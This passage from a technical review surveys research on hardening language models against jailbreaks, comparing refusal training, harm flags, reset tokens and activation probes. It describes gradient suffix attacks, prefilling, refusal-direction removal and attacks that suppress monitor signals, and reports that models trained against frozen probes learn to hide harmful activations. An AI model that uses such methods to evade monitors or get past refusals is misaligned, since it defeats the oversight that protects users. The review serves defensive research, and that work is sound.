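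A flag also gives a graded measurement, whereas a refusal in a test shows only what the model wrote that time. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) built a tree of each model's most likely continuations, had a judge label the ends of the branches, and added up the probability of the harmful ones. Four models refused every plain request when the software always picked the most likely token, so a count of refusals would have rated them equal, but the harmful continuations had an average probability of 0.4% on two Qwen models and 21.1% on a Mistral model.

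Testing refusals also requires a judge to decide what counts as harmful, and that decision can change the result. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their ranking depended on how it measured success. Testing a flag doesn't require a judge if the developer supplies text already known to be harmful, because the result is the flag's probability on that text. When the model writes freely, the developer still needs a judge, because the model is right not to flag a harmless reply. For the red flag tests, Xhonneux and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether a reply was a refusal.

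### Who has to act

All of these advantages depend on the provider's software reading the flag before the text reaches the user. Flag training leaves the harmful answer in place, so reading the flag afterwards makes the model no safer than before. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that developers might rely on the flag too much and do less to remove harmful abilities, and they advise against using it as the only protection for very capable models.

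Refusal needs no such software, so it works in a downloaded copy, in a product whose developer never set up monitoring, and when a user simply asks a harmful question. Refusal training helps in these cases, where a flag cannot, but it offers much less protection against a determined attacker who has the weights.

### Combining a flag with a refusal

In the simplest combination, the model refuses what it can and the provider monitors the flag on any requests it answers. If refusal failed on 20% of attacked requests and the flag independently missed 10% of the resulting answers, 2% of attacked requests would get past both. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a signal-suppressing attack looks for inputs on which both fail.

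Training refusals and flags together creates a conflict, because the away loss lowers the probability of harmful text while the after-flag loss preserves the reference model's continuation of it. A developer can avoid this by training the refusals first and then using the refusing model as the reference for flag training, so that the after-flag loss preserves the refusals too. Only one of the red flag experiments tested such a pairing, by adding a CAT module and a flag module after harmful fine-tuning. It went well, but it used a single small model.

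*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) builds the combination into the reply by training a model to write a reset token in the middle of an unsafe answer and then start again with a safe one. The software discards everything up to the token. The model was trained first on unsafe openings followed by a reset and a safe reply, then on pairs of replies that showed when a reset was an improvement. With this training, Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 1.5% of ordinary harmful requests, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. The classifier that judged these replies had also chosen where the resets went in the training data, which may make the result look better than it is.

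Without any adversarial training, the reset also helped against attacks. On Llama 3, prefilling succeeded on 2.6% of requests instead of 85.0%, and GCG on 16.5% instead of 62.5%. AutoDAN still succeeded on 37.0%.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a signal-suppressing attack. It used GCG to make a harmful reply more likely and a hinge penalty to push the reset token's probability below about 0.007 at every position. When the model began to comply and then reset, the attack added the text before the reset to its target and continued, so that it could also suppress resets at positions it had not yet covered. The search took up to an hour per request on one GPU.

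| Model and attack | Attack succeeded | Model reset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, signal-suppressing | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GCG | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, signal-suppressing | 27.5% | 34.5% |

The attack roughly halved the resets on Llama 3, but the attack's success rate hardly rose. In at least 42.5% of cases the model neither reset nor gave a harmful answer. That fits the idea that suppressing a signal makes compliance harder to obtain, although a better search might have achieved both suppression and compliance. AutoDAN was more effective than this attack on both models, even though it did not target the reset. Its long, readable prompts were unlike anything in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training as the natural next step.

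The strictness of this combination can also be adjusted. On harmful test requests, the resets cut effective generation speed by about 12% and delayed the first useful word by about a second. A mild bias against the reset token removed most of this slowdown at a similar level of safety, while a very strong bias doubled the rate of unsafe replies. On ordinary requests, the model almost never reset.

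## What changes when the signal is read from the model's activations?

Hardening a flag means retraining the model, but with a probe the developer can retrain the model, the probe, or both. The attacker's task is much the same. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that attacks optimised against many kinds of activation monitor could get past them while the model still complied. In the 2026 version, they add that some probe designs are more robust than others. They also tried a defence called obfuscated adversarial training (OAT), where "obfuscated" refers to activations that look harmless to the monitor although the model is doing something harmful.

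### Retraining the model around a frozen probe

OAT starts with an ordinary probe. Bailey and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on the activations of Llama 3 8B, using harmless conversations and harmful requests followed by harmful answers. After 1,024 training steps they froze it. From then on, only a LoRA module in the model changed, over 2,048 steps of this kind:

1. Append a suffix of freely adjustable embeddings to each harmful request in the batch.
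2. Optimise each suffix for 32 rounds with the joint objective, so that the harmful answer becomes likely and the probe's score falls.
3. Run the model on the request, the suffix and the harmful answer, and compute the probe's loss with "harmful" as the correct label. Compute the probe's loss on harmless conversations too.
4. Update the LoRA module to lower these losses, with a KL penalty to limit other changes.

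With e* for the suffix that the search finds and s for the probe's score, the outer loss for a logistic-regression probe amounts to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAT}} = -\log s\big(h_\theta(u \oplus e^*, v)\big) - \log\big(1 - s(h_\theta(x, y))\big) + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here u and v are a harmful request and its answer, x and y are a harmless conversation, and ⊕ joins the suffix to the request. The probe's weights w and b don't change, so θ affects the first two terms only through the activations h. To lower the loss, the model has to process harmful text differently, so that its activations land on the "harmful" side of the probe's fixed boundary. If an attack has pushed the score down to 0.01, raising it to 0.99 means raising the weighted sum inside the probe by 2 ln 99, or about 9.2.

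As in flag training, no term in the loss rewards refusal. But raising a flag's probability lowers the probability of ordinary words, while a probe's score can rise without directly taking probability from any word.

### How far the attack budget rose

During training, the probe learned to recognise more of OAT's own attacks. Bailey and colleagues then ran a much longer attack on the finished model. They optimised one universal suffix over many harmful requests and then applied it to new ones. They set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless examples.

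| Model | Attack steps | Time on one GPU | Requests with a harmful reply | Attacked cases the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 256 | about 10 minutes | 95% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B after OAT | 16,384 | about 10 hours | 35% | 0% |

The attack on the OAT model took 64 times as many steps and obtained harmful replies to far fewer requests, so the factor of 64 understates how much harder it became to reach the original 95%. OAT doesn't train refusals, so the lower rate probably means that compliance and suppression had become harder to achieve together. Attacking the same model with compliance as the only goal would test this explanation. If that attack also reached only 35%, the training would instead have made the model less likely to comply.

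Ten hours of computing is still a modest amount. Because the suffix is universal, the attacker computes it once and can then reuse it on new requests. The attacker does need the weights and the probe, but the experiment was meant to test whether training had removed the weakness, and the weakness remained.

The training attacks ran for only 32 rounds each, while the final attack ran for 512 times as many. Longer searches during training might further increase the compute an attacker needs, but doubling the rounds would nearly double the developer's compute, because the search accounts for about 65,500 of the optimisation steps in a run, against 2,048 updates to the model. Bailey and colleagues describe OAT as an early investigation and suggest measuring how the balance between attacker and developer shifts as both use more compute.

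### Why a longer attack outgrew the correction

In 2026 one researcher tested two smaller models trained in this way, versions of Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters. Each had six frozen linear probes at different layers. With full knowledge of the model and all six probes, the researcher perturbed every token of the user's prompt and varied the number of attack rounds. Running 20 harmful requests from three random starting points each gave 60 cases per model. The threshold flagged 5 of 500 harmless examples. A separate model rated the harmfulness of each freely written reply from 0 to 1.

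| Rounds of attack | 1B: cases detected | 1B: mean harmfulness | 3B: cases detected | 3B: mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 0.68 | 61.7% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.7% | 0.73 | 35.0% | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0% | 0.77 | 13.3% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

At 256 rounds, the probes detected 0 of 60 cases on each model, while harmfulness averaged about 0.81. The attacks evaded the probes because of the suppression term. When the attack aimed only at compliance, the probes detected every case at every budget. Suppressing the probes reduced harmfulness only slightly at 256 rounds, since attacks that ignored them averaged 0.85.

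The probes also fired on 95% of the harmful requests sent without an attack to the smaller model, and on all of those sent to the larger one, although both models refused most of them. So the probes respond at least partly to the request, not only to harmful content in the reply. Firing on a refusal does no harm if the provider only blocks the reply. But, as with a flag, a probe that relies on the request is easier to attack.

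To see why the defence gave way, it helps to follow what the LoRA modules add to the probe's reading. A transformer passes a running total of activations, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. A LoRA module on one of these outputs, with input a, changes the reading along the probe's direction w by

$$c(a) = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\big(w^\top B\big)\big(A\,a\big)$$

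The first bracket measures how well the module's output lines up with the probe, and it is fixed once training ends. The second bracket depends on the input, so an attacker can influence it.

Both models had modules whose main output direction aligned well with the probe's direction. The cosine between the two was 0.59 to 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the larger one. A perfect match would be 1, and two random directions would be close to 0. The modules could therefore produce a "harmful" signal that the probe could detect, but the attack controlled how strong it was.

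In the smaller model, the correction was too weak. At 32 rounds, the attack had moved the total output of the relevant modules by 0.100 towards "harmless", averaged over the probe layers, and the LoRA part had moved by 0.012 in the opposite direction. At 256 rounds the figures were 0.307 and 0.019. The correction had grown by about two thirds while the attack's effect had tripled.

The larger model's correction first grew and then shrank as the attack went on. Its LoRA modules contributed 0.062 towards "harmful" on unattacked requests and 0.085 after 32 rounds of attack, but only 0.021, about a third of the unattacked level, after 256. The longer search had found inputs that weakened the modules' contribution but did not turn it towards "harmless".

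A further test supports this account. The researcher deleted the part of the LoRA modules that aligned with the probes and compared the result with deleting an equally large part in an unrelated direction. At 32 rounds, deleting the aligned part reduced detection by 10.6 percentage points more than the comparison deletion in the smaller model and 7.8 more in the larger. At 256 rounds, there was no detection left for either deletion to reduce. The aligned part was therefore one of several things helping the probes. Other LoRA modules changed what reached these outputs, and most of their effect passed through the model's original weights.

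In the smaller model, the correction also appeared when the attack perturbed harmless requests, so it was partly a response to the perturbation itself. Flag training risks teaching the model the same shortcut. The shortcut caused no false alarms on 20 unperturbed harmless requests, but those are an easy test.

The study used a single training seed, so it has only one set of LoRA modules and probes for each model size. The three starting points varied only the attack. The study also has no matched control, such as the same model with ordinary fine-tuning or without OAT, so nobody can tell whether OAT produced the aligned modules or how much it raised the budget the attacker needed. The larger model resisted the attack for longer, but two models trained once each can't establish a trend with size.

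### Simulating suppression by removing a direction

Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the search and removes the refusal feature instead. They estimated that feature at each layer by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, both read at the last token of the prompt:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top h$$

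The second expression removes the feature by subtracting the part of the activations that points along r̂, which is r scaled to length 1.

The program removes the feature from the model's activations on some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It also trains the model on harmless requests with the feature left in place. The feature's direction drifts as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recalculated it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This requires extra forward passes but no gradient search.

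Two experiments support using this removal as a stand-in for an attack. Four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR, moved the activations in roughly the same direction as the removal does. When Yu and colleagues held the feature at its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. A third experiment is less convincing. Removing features from the last few layers reduced the model's preference for refusing more than nearly all of 99 random perturbations did. But random directions are a weak baseline in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search could find directions that reduce this preference much more.

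The next table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three automatic judges, and the number of forward and backward passes each training method needs. CAT is the embedding-based refusal training that Xhonneux and colleagues developed.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Feature removed | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | none |
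| Llama 3 8B, refusals without attacks | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 1 / 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 11 / 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 11 / 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | none |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 11 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 1.5 / 1 |

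ReFAT roughly matched the more compute-intensive methods against GCG and did better against PAIR. Its large lead in the "feature removed" column is less surprising, because that test applies the same operation as its training. Other researchers had trained and released the latent adversarial training model, so its row also reflects a different training set.

Some GCG attacks still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama 3. They often made the model switch to Italian or heavy slang, unlike the plain English requests that Yu and colleagues used to calculate the feature. Training against a feature calculated from narrow data evidently leaves the model vulnerable to some other attacks.

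The refusal feature is closely related to a safety signal, because a model's reading along it predicts fairly well whether a request is harmful. ReFAT and OAT both address attacks that erase such a reading. OAT trains the model to restore the reading so that an outside monitor can use it, whereas ReFAT trains the model to refuse without it, which gives the provider nothing to monitor.

A developer could adapt ReFAT to a probe by removing the probe's direction, w, from the activations and training the model to restore it. The removal would have to happen at an earlier layer than the probe's. Removing w at the probe's own layer would fix the score at σ(b) for every input, and no change to the model's weights could raise it. ReFAT's weakness would also be worse here, because the inner step would train the model against only one way of suppressing the probe's score, while a gradient search could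 find others.

### Retraining the probe and leaving the model alone

Changing only the probe is much easier for a provider than retraining the model. The model's replies stay the same unless the probe blocks one, and the provider can deploy a new probe without repeating safety tests on the model itself. The approach depends on whether a probe can learn from enough suppressed examples to catch new ones.

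Bailey and colleagues tested this with probes that read the last token of the prompt. In each round, they optimised a suffix against the current probe, then trained a new probe on the activations from that suffix and all earlier ones. The new probe always caught every previous suffix, but even after more than 70 rounds, a new suffix could still get past it. They tried two types of probe, a small neural network and a growing collection of linear probes that flagged a prompt if any member did. Attacks on the collection succeeded less consistently, producing harmful replies to about half the requests on average. The team couldn't rule out that many more rounds would produce a robust probe, but they saw no clear sign of progress.

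This result explains why OAT retrains the model. If the model can represent harmful content in very many ways, a probe has to learn them one at a time, whereas retraining the model might reduce their number.

Google's probes for its Gemini models also leave the model fixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed for Gemini's users. Most of the paper concerns the length of prompts in real use, which can be far longer than those in the training data, rather than adversarial attacks.

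A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens tends to miss harmful requests in long prompts because the harmless tokens dilute the average. If a harmful request takes up 90 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it contributes only one ten-thousandth of the scores being averaged. In the tests, this probe missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and reports the highest one. It missed 3.0%, despite being trained only on short prompts. Training an older design directly on long prompts gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

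Jailbreaks were harder for the probes. The team tested the probes on publicly known jailbreaks and on a set it called adaptive red teaming, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story. The figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
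| Selected probe | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Most sensitive probe | 0.8 | 3.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The selected probe did well on known jailbreaks but missed over 40% of the stories. Another probe caught nearly all the stories, but it would have interrupted almost half of ordinary long conversations. The stories were also not a demanding test, because each came from a single rewrite. The team kept this method because an earlier version with repeated feedback did no better. A gradient search on the probe's score would be a far stronger attack. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

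They combine the probe with a slower language model, which classifies only the prompts the probe is uncertain about. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. This may help against partial suppression, because an attack that only moves the score into the uncertain range triggers the second check. It doesn't help if an attack lowers the score to the level of ordinary text, because the probe then clears the prompt without sending it to the language model.

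The developer could also update the model and the probe together, refitting the probe on the model's new activations under attack after each OAT update, so that both adapt to keep harmful text recognisable. OAT keeps its probe frozen, so it doesn't test this idea. One danger is that training could find an easier solution, in which the model's activations mark any strange-looking input and the probe learns to detect that mark instead of harm. Perturbed harmless requests in the training data would therefore be even more important than they are with a frozen probe.

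### Training a model to lower the probe's score

The probe defences above are all meant to raise the probe's score on harmful text. Other work trains models to lower a probe's score, in the hope that the model will stop doing whatever the probe detects. Both methods backpropagate a probe's loss into the model's weights, so they can look alike in code, but their gradients point in opposite directions for a given harmful text.

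A model can lower its probe score by no longer producing harmful text, or by producing it with activations that the probe no longer detects. The second would leave the provider worse off than before, because the model would still be harmful and the probe would no longer work. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for deception detectors, because training against them may teach a model to disguise its deception rather than to be honest.

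*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests when each outcome occurs. For harmfulness, the team began with two models that readily complied, a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral 7B model that had no such safeguards. At each step, the model writes replies, a probe scores every token, and the model is penalised for each score z above −1, where positive scores mean "harmful":

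$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\, 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The set 𝒯 contains the tokens of the replies, and the KL term keeps the model close to the original on harmless conversations. The gradient passes through the activations, not through the choice of words. Training can therefore change what the model writes only indirectly, by shifting the activations that later layers use to predict the next word.

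With a frozen probe, the model took the second option and moved its activations across the probe's boundary. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the Llama 3.2 study. The other version refitted the probe after every update, using the same labelled examples but with activations from the current model. Crossing an old boundary then gave no lasting reduction in the loss, because each refit moved the boundary to match the new activations. Harmfulness dropped substantially, and scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

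| Method | Model | Probe | Effect sought on the score for harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAT | Updated | Frozen | Higher, even under attack |
| Gemini probes | Fixed | Trained | Higher |
| Training against a frozen probe | Updated | Frozen | Lower |
| Training against an updated probe | Updated | Refitted after each step | The model lowers it, the probe restores it |

A frozen probe is thus useful in OAT, although it fails when the model is trained against it. In OAT, the model's updates support the probe's purpose, so the outer step does not push the model to exploit the probe's blind spots, and only the attacker has an incentive to do so.

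Training reduced harm, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies at the checkpoints the team selected. The models often reinterpreted a request, for example by answering a question about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb" dish, or wrote text that promised instructions but contained none. Many replies, especially from Mistral, were disrupted. The loss penalizes certain activations but does not specify what a good answer would be.

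A separate experiment on honesty gave cleaner results. Qwen3-14B's score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them, and the replies stayed coherent.

After training, the team fitted new linear probes from scratch to see whether the models had become harder to monitor. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For harmfulness it was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the starting models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Training against the updated probes had therefore not erased either distinction, at least on examples like those used to train the probes.

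But AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no provider would use. Bailey and colleagues point out that even a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can be useless if the provider tolerates only 1% false positives. Values near 0.88 suggest that the harmfulness probes were not accurate enough, before or after training, to be the only monitor on a public service.

Harmfulness also stayed low when the team used GCG and prefilled replies to attack the models trained with updated sets of non-linear probes. Removing the refusal direction again had little effect on these models, changing their harmfulness by at most 0.07, while it raised that of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76. None of these attacks was adaptive, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cautions, so they cannot establish that the models are secure. The team tested the new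 probes under even easier conditions, using ordinary examples without any attack designed to keep the probes' scores down.

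## Does the robustness carry over to attacks not used in training?

A developer can train on only a few of the attacks that an attacker could use. Some robustness usually carries over to the others, but how much depends on what the attacker changes. Published success rates often combine the effects of several changes, so it is hard to tell which ones a defence can resist.

### What can change between training and testing

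The simplest change is to give the attack a larger budget, by running the same search for longer or letting it alter more tokens. This was enough to defeat the OAT probes.

An attacker without the weights can change only the tokens, not the embeddings directly. Close to a given request, training on embedding attacks covers more inputs than a user could type, but typed text can also differ from the request by much more than the training limit ε allows. The red flag extension trains on embedding attacks, so its value against ordinary users depends on whether the robustness carries over to typed attacks.

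The attacker can also switch algorithms, for example from GCG's odd tokens to PAIR's fluent rewrites, or use topics and languages missing from the training data.

An adaptive attacker targets the signal itself. A test can use attacks that are new in every other respect but don't target the signal, as in STShield's main tests. Much of the research on transfer concerns refusal training, which has no signal to target. This research helps estimate how far adversarial training generalises, but a signal can fail in a way that refusal tests don't measure.

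### Training on short suffixes, testing on long ones

GCG appends a suffix to a request. A longer suffix gives the search more freedom but takes more time and memory to optimise, so a developer would prefer to train on short ones. In *"Short-length" Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend "Long-length" Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and Wang (2025) proved for a simplified model that training on suffixes of length about √M can be enough to defend against suffixes of length M.

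The simplified model is a one-layer transformer with its nonlinear parts removed. It receives N example points with their correct values, all produced by the same linear rule, and has to predict the value of a new point. The attacker appends M further examples and shifts each of them by up to a fixed distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If training used M_train shifted examples and the test uses M_test, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

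$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

where d is the number of coordinates of each point. Only the last term depends on the attack. Making the test suffix four times as long multiplies it by 16, and doubling the training suffix divides it by 16, so the two changes cancel.

The bound leaves out constant factors, so it gives the rate at which the training length has to grow but does not show that training on 11-token suffixes protects a model against 120-token ones. The proof also minimises a simpler upper bound on the training loss instead of the loss itself, and it assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the rest of the input.

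To see whether real models behave similarly, Fu and colleagues took five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and trained six versions of each to refuse under GCG attacks, using suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They then attacked every version with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens, which gave 48 success rates per model. If the theory applies, the success rate should rise with the ratio √M_test / M_train. The table gives the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. BEAST is another attack that searches for a suffix, but without using gradients.

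| Model | GCG, used in training | BEAST, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |

The GCG column shows results for the same attack with a larger budget, and robustness transferred well. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. The correlation doesn't show that the square root is the right form, because any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would probably correlate too. The 48 points for each model also come from only six trained versions, so they aren't 48 independent observations.

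The BEAST column shows results for an attack that uses a different algorithm from the one used in training. On Llama 3, the ratio accounts for only about 7% of the variation in BEAST's success rate (the square of the 0.26 correlation). The training still helped, since BEAST succeeded on at most half of the requests on the two models with the weakest correlations. But longer training suffixes did not reliably give more protection against BEAST, and Fu and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several attacks.

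An attacker can also keep the suffix short and search for longer. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tried this on StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model to ignore instructions hidden in its data. Running standard GCG for many more than its usual 500 steps barely helped, but a stronger version of the search succeeded on up to 100% of cases against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. This showed that standard GCG had got stuck even though both defences had weaknesses to find. The stronger version uses copies of the model saved during the defence's training, which an outsider would rarely have, so it is mainly useful for auditing.

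### From embeddings to tokens

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs embeddings, yet it made models more resistant to typed attacks. Fu and Wang offer an explanation, using the same kind of simplified transformer with one addition. Each input is first multiplied by an embedding matrix W. During training, the attack shifts the embeddings by up to ε. In the test, the attacker shifts the last M of the N inputs by up to ρ, before the multiplication. The error is then at most of the order of

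$$\Big(1 + \frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} \;+\; 1$$

The singular values σ of W are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε increases the denominator and so lowers the bound, even though the test attack doesn't change the embeddings directly.

Multiplying by W turns a single shift of length ρ into one of length at most σ_max·ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value of W. If σ_max·ρ is smaller than ε, the training attack could already have made the same change.

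This falls well short of a guarantee for real models. The constant at the end of the bound remains no matter how large ε is. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so changing ε might change them too. Users also can't shift a word slightly, because replacing a token swaps its entire embedding, which may be a much larger change than the training attack was allowed to make.

Fu and Wang also trained six real models with CAT, using an ε of 0.05, and tested them with six attacks on 100 harmful requests. Four of the attacks add a suffix of tokens. The others are PAIR and DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fictional scenes. The test attacks therefore differ from the training attacks in two ways at once, because they change tokens instead of embeddings and use different algorithms. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before and after CAT. The win rate is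 the share of answers to ordinary questions that a judge model preferred to those of Davinci003, an old OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success | BEAST success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 81.8 → 14.4 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 65.8 → 5.0 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 18.2 → 17.2 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
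| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 20.8 → 4.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 71.6 → 21.2 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 37.2 → 11.2 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

The success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. (The exception was GCQ, another suffix attack, which rose from 5.6% to 8.0% on Llama 2.) This is good evidence that embedding training transfers to text. However, although Mistral became one of the most robust models, training also made it much worse at ordinary questions, where its answers lost to Davinci003's about five times in six. This decline may explain some of its robustness, since a model that is worse at answering anything will also give fewer harmful answers.

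The bound implies that CAT should do better with a matrix whose singular values are similar, because very large values increase the numerator and very small ones reduce the denominator. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values. On Vicuna, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% at almost the same win rate. But Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain a recovery in usefulness. In tests on two models, making the penalty up to five times stronger had no consistent effect. The experiments therefore give little evidence that making the singular values more similar improves CAT.

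### Requests that the training data missed

An embedding attack searches near a request that is already in the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why robust models still fail against simple attacks, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. They separate two sources of error, and a better search reduces only the first. The inner search may miss the worst change near a given request, and the training requests may be a poor sample of all those that could lead to a harmful answer.

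Hu and colleagues' remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of writing from left to right. The developer supplies a harmful answer, and the diffusion model fills in prompts that could have come before it. For each of HarmBench's training behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, for a total of 1,600. They then ran CAT on those prompts.

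The figures below are the percentages of 100 JailbreakBench requests on which an attack succeeded. Best-of-N keeps making random changes to a request until one works, and inpainting uses a diffusion model to write the prompt. MixAT is a defence that trains on both embedding and text attacks.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
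| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B, generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 |

CAT's robustness carried over to GCG, PAIR and best-of-N, but inpainting still succeeded on nearly nine in ten requests. Robustness to several new attacks is evidently a poor predictor of robustness to another.

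DAT's large lead in the last column comes almost entirely from inpainting, and on Llama 3 it did no better overall than CAT against the other attacks. Unlike CAT, DAT was trained on prompts generated in the same way as inpainting's, though for different requests. The comparison shows that the gap exists and that training can narrow it, but not that DAT is robust to prompts its generator would never produce. The main tests did not include requests in the past tense or in translation.

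The version trained on generated prompts without an embedding attack resisted inpainting well, but best-of-N attacks succeeded on 88% of requests. Training on varied prompts and training with an embedding attack protect against different attacks, so a developer needs both.

The quality of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time after training with one generated prompt per behaviour, and 22% of the time after training with 16. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 *least* effective prompts instead, it succeeded 61% of the time, which is worse than training on a single effective one. The model learns little from prompts that would not have produced a harmful answer anyway.

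They also prove a bound on how much the model's risk on real requests can differ from its risk on generated ones:

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2B\eta$$

B is the largest possible size of the loss, and η measures how far the generated prompts differ from real ones on average, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Two risks of size at most B cannot differ by more than 2B, so the bound is useful only if the generator imitates real requests closely. There is no direct way to measure η for something as varied as language.

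DAT also lowered the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered, from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama 3 and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen.

### Training attacks that all produce the same kind of answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that robustness carries over poorly because training attacks produce too little variety in harmful answers. Most training attacks push the model towards one fixed reply. ReFAT removes the refusal direction instead, which doesn't target a fixed reply but mostly produces plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce role play, hypothetical scenarios, code and text in other languages.

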